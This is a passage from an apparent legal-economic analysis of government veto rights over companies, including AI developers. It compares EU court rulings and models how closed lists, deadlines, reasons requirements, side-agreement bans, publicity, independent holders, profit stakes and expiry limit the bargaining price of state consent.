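Belgium held shares in a gas supplier and a pipeline company to protect its energy supply. The companies had to notify the minister of plans affecting pipelines and other strategic assets, but they did not need permission in advance. The minister had a strict time limit for objecting, could object only if the plan threatened the country's energy policy, and had to give formal reasons that a court could review.

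In 2023 the same court applied a similar approach to a statutory veto. Hungary had blocked a buyer with foreign owners from purchasing a quarry company, citing the supply of gravel, sand and clay for construction. The court did not accept that this supply was important enough to be a matter of public security. American courts cannot review a presidential finding of that kind.

But EU law leaves some room for trading. As the sale of Vivo suggests, a government may be able to use an unlawful veto until a court stops it, and perhaps for a while afterwards. The Belgian safeguards apply to formal objections, so they do not prevent a company from offering a concession before the minister objects. National courts can also be lenient. The Rome court that heard UniCredit's challenge let stand Italy's demand that the bank leave Russia.

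### Limiting what the state can block, and for how long

The drafters of a veto right can make it harder to trade. In the hypothetical funding round, where V was $10 billion, the veto holder would sell its consent for $5 billion in cash if the two sides had equal bargaining weights.

A **closed list** names every act that needs consent and leaves all others to the company. It lowers V by giving the company more alternatives. Suppose the list covers new shares but not loans, and a loan would leave the developer $4 billion worse off than the funding round. V then falls to $4 billion and the price of consent to $2 billion. The state can undermine the list with vague items such as "material transactions", or by insisting that a loan the lender can convert into shares counts as a share issue.

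Companies can exploit a closed list as well. If the list covers the sale of a subsidiary but not licensing, a developer could license the subsidiary's most valuable models to a foreign buyer and keep the subsidiary as a shell. A state that accepts a closed list gives up the power to stop harmful acts that nobody foresaw, which is a serious loss when the technology changes every few months.

A **deadline with deemed consent** lets the company go ahead if the holder has not answered within, say, 30 days. It mainly lowers β by limiting how much the company can lose by waiting. In the earlier example of delay, the company would have an answer after losing about $1 million of the merger's value, instead of giving up after eight months. An official could get around the deadline by calling the application incomplete, sending new questions each week, or suggesting that the company withdraw and refile.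 Companies in American security reviews often refile when time runs short.

A deadline can also help the state if a refusal is final. An official can wait until the last afternoon and demand nearly the whole gain, because the company has no time to make another offer. The company therefore needs a right to reapply at once. Under deemed consent, an understaffed ministry may let a dangerous deal through by accident, or refuse every application it has not finished reading. Allowing one extension, with reasons, would reduce both risks.

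### Reasons, side agreements and publicity

**Written reasons** for a refusal improve the company's fallback if a court can review them quickly. If the company has a 60 per cent chance of overturning a baseless refusal before investors leave, its fallback is worth $6 billion, so V falls from $10 billion to $4 billion and the price from $5 billion to $2 billion. Reasons do little good if the official can write "national security" and the judge must accept it. But requiring real reasons can expose intelligence sources, and it stops officials from acting on a well-founded suspicion they cannot yet prove. A judge could read secret evidence privately, but the company could not then answer it.

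Under a **ban on side agreements**, the state may approve, refuse, or set conditions that reduce the harm the veto exists to prevent, but it may not take t or any unrelated concession worth b. A company could still volunteer a concession, as Verizon did with its diversity programmes, so the rule should also forbid officials to count voluntary promises that would fail a nexus test. Both sides could also sign a statement that they have no other understandings, like the one OpenAI and California made, with penalties for lying. Even so, a favour that arrives a year later would be very hard to connect to the consent.

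The ban suits states better than private investors, who may need compensation before they will agree to a deal that harms them.

If publication made exposure certain in the funding example, the cost of slanted answers (k) would rise from $14.1 billion to $35.1 billion, and their value to the government (b) would fall sharply once voters knew about them. An official can avoid a publication rule by telephoning, as the Commerce Secretary did over Granite City, or by classifying the documents.

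Publicity can encourage some demands. A minister who saves jobs wants voters to know, so b rises, and publication may push officials towards popular but wasteful concessions. Publication can also reduce safety, since a test report showing how a model helps with a cyberattack would be useful to attackers. A government could delay publishing such reports or show them privately to a legislative committee, but then fewer people could check for favours.

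### Who holds the veto, and when it ends

An **independent holder**, such as a trustee with a fixed term and a secure budget, would have less use for a concession, which lowers b for the person who decides. A trustee gains nothing from a minister's good headlines, so has little reason to delay a harmless funding round. Politicians or the company could still influence the choice of trustee or offer the trustee an attractive next job. Voters would also lose some control, because they can punish a minister for approving a dangerous deal but cannot remove a trustee. In an emergency, a trustee may not have access to the intelligence that a minister sees.

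A **profit stake** lowers the cash price a holder demands for its consent, as in the merger example, but deters demands for favours less reliably. If a concession costs the firm k and is worth b to the holder, a holder that owns a fraction s of the firm loses s × k and gains b. It therefore benefits from the demand unless s is greater than b ÷ k. In the funding example, a state would need to own more than 71 per cent of the developer to lose by demanding a copy of the weights. For slanted answers, 29 per cent would be enough. No stake would deter the demand for public praise, because the praise was worth more to the minister than it cost the developer. A stake also restrains a government less if one department receives the dividends and another holds the veto.

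Owning a stake in the firm also makes the veto holder more lenient about real dangers. If an act is worth $10 billion to the firm, a state that owns 30 per cent gains $3 billion from it, and so has a financial reason to allow the act if it values the harm at less than $3 billion. The stake reduces the holder's demands, but this leniency is a serious drawback in a veto meant to stop an unsafe model or a sale to a hostile state.

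**Expiry** leaves fewer future consents to bargain over, so a reputation for toughness is worth less. The refusal in the earlier example became worthwhile only after three more deals. If the veto lapsed after two, refusing would not be worthwhile, and the company would have less reason to believe the threat. The state could demand an extension in exchange for its last consent, and the company could postpone a harmful plan until the veto expires.

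A fixed end date suits a temporary purpose, such as protecting a newly privatised firm while it adjusts. But an AI developer's models may be more dangerous in ten years than today, so with a fixed end date the state could lose its veto just as the risk grew. A statute could instead make the veto lapse every few years unless the legislature voted to renew it. Ministers would then have to defend their record in public to keep the veto, and could not get an extension by pressing the company for one.
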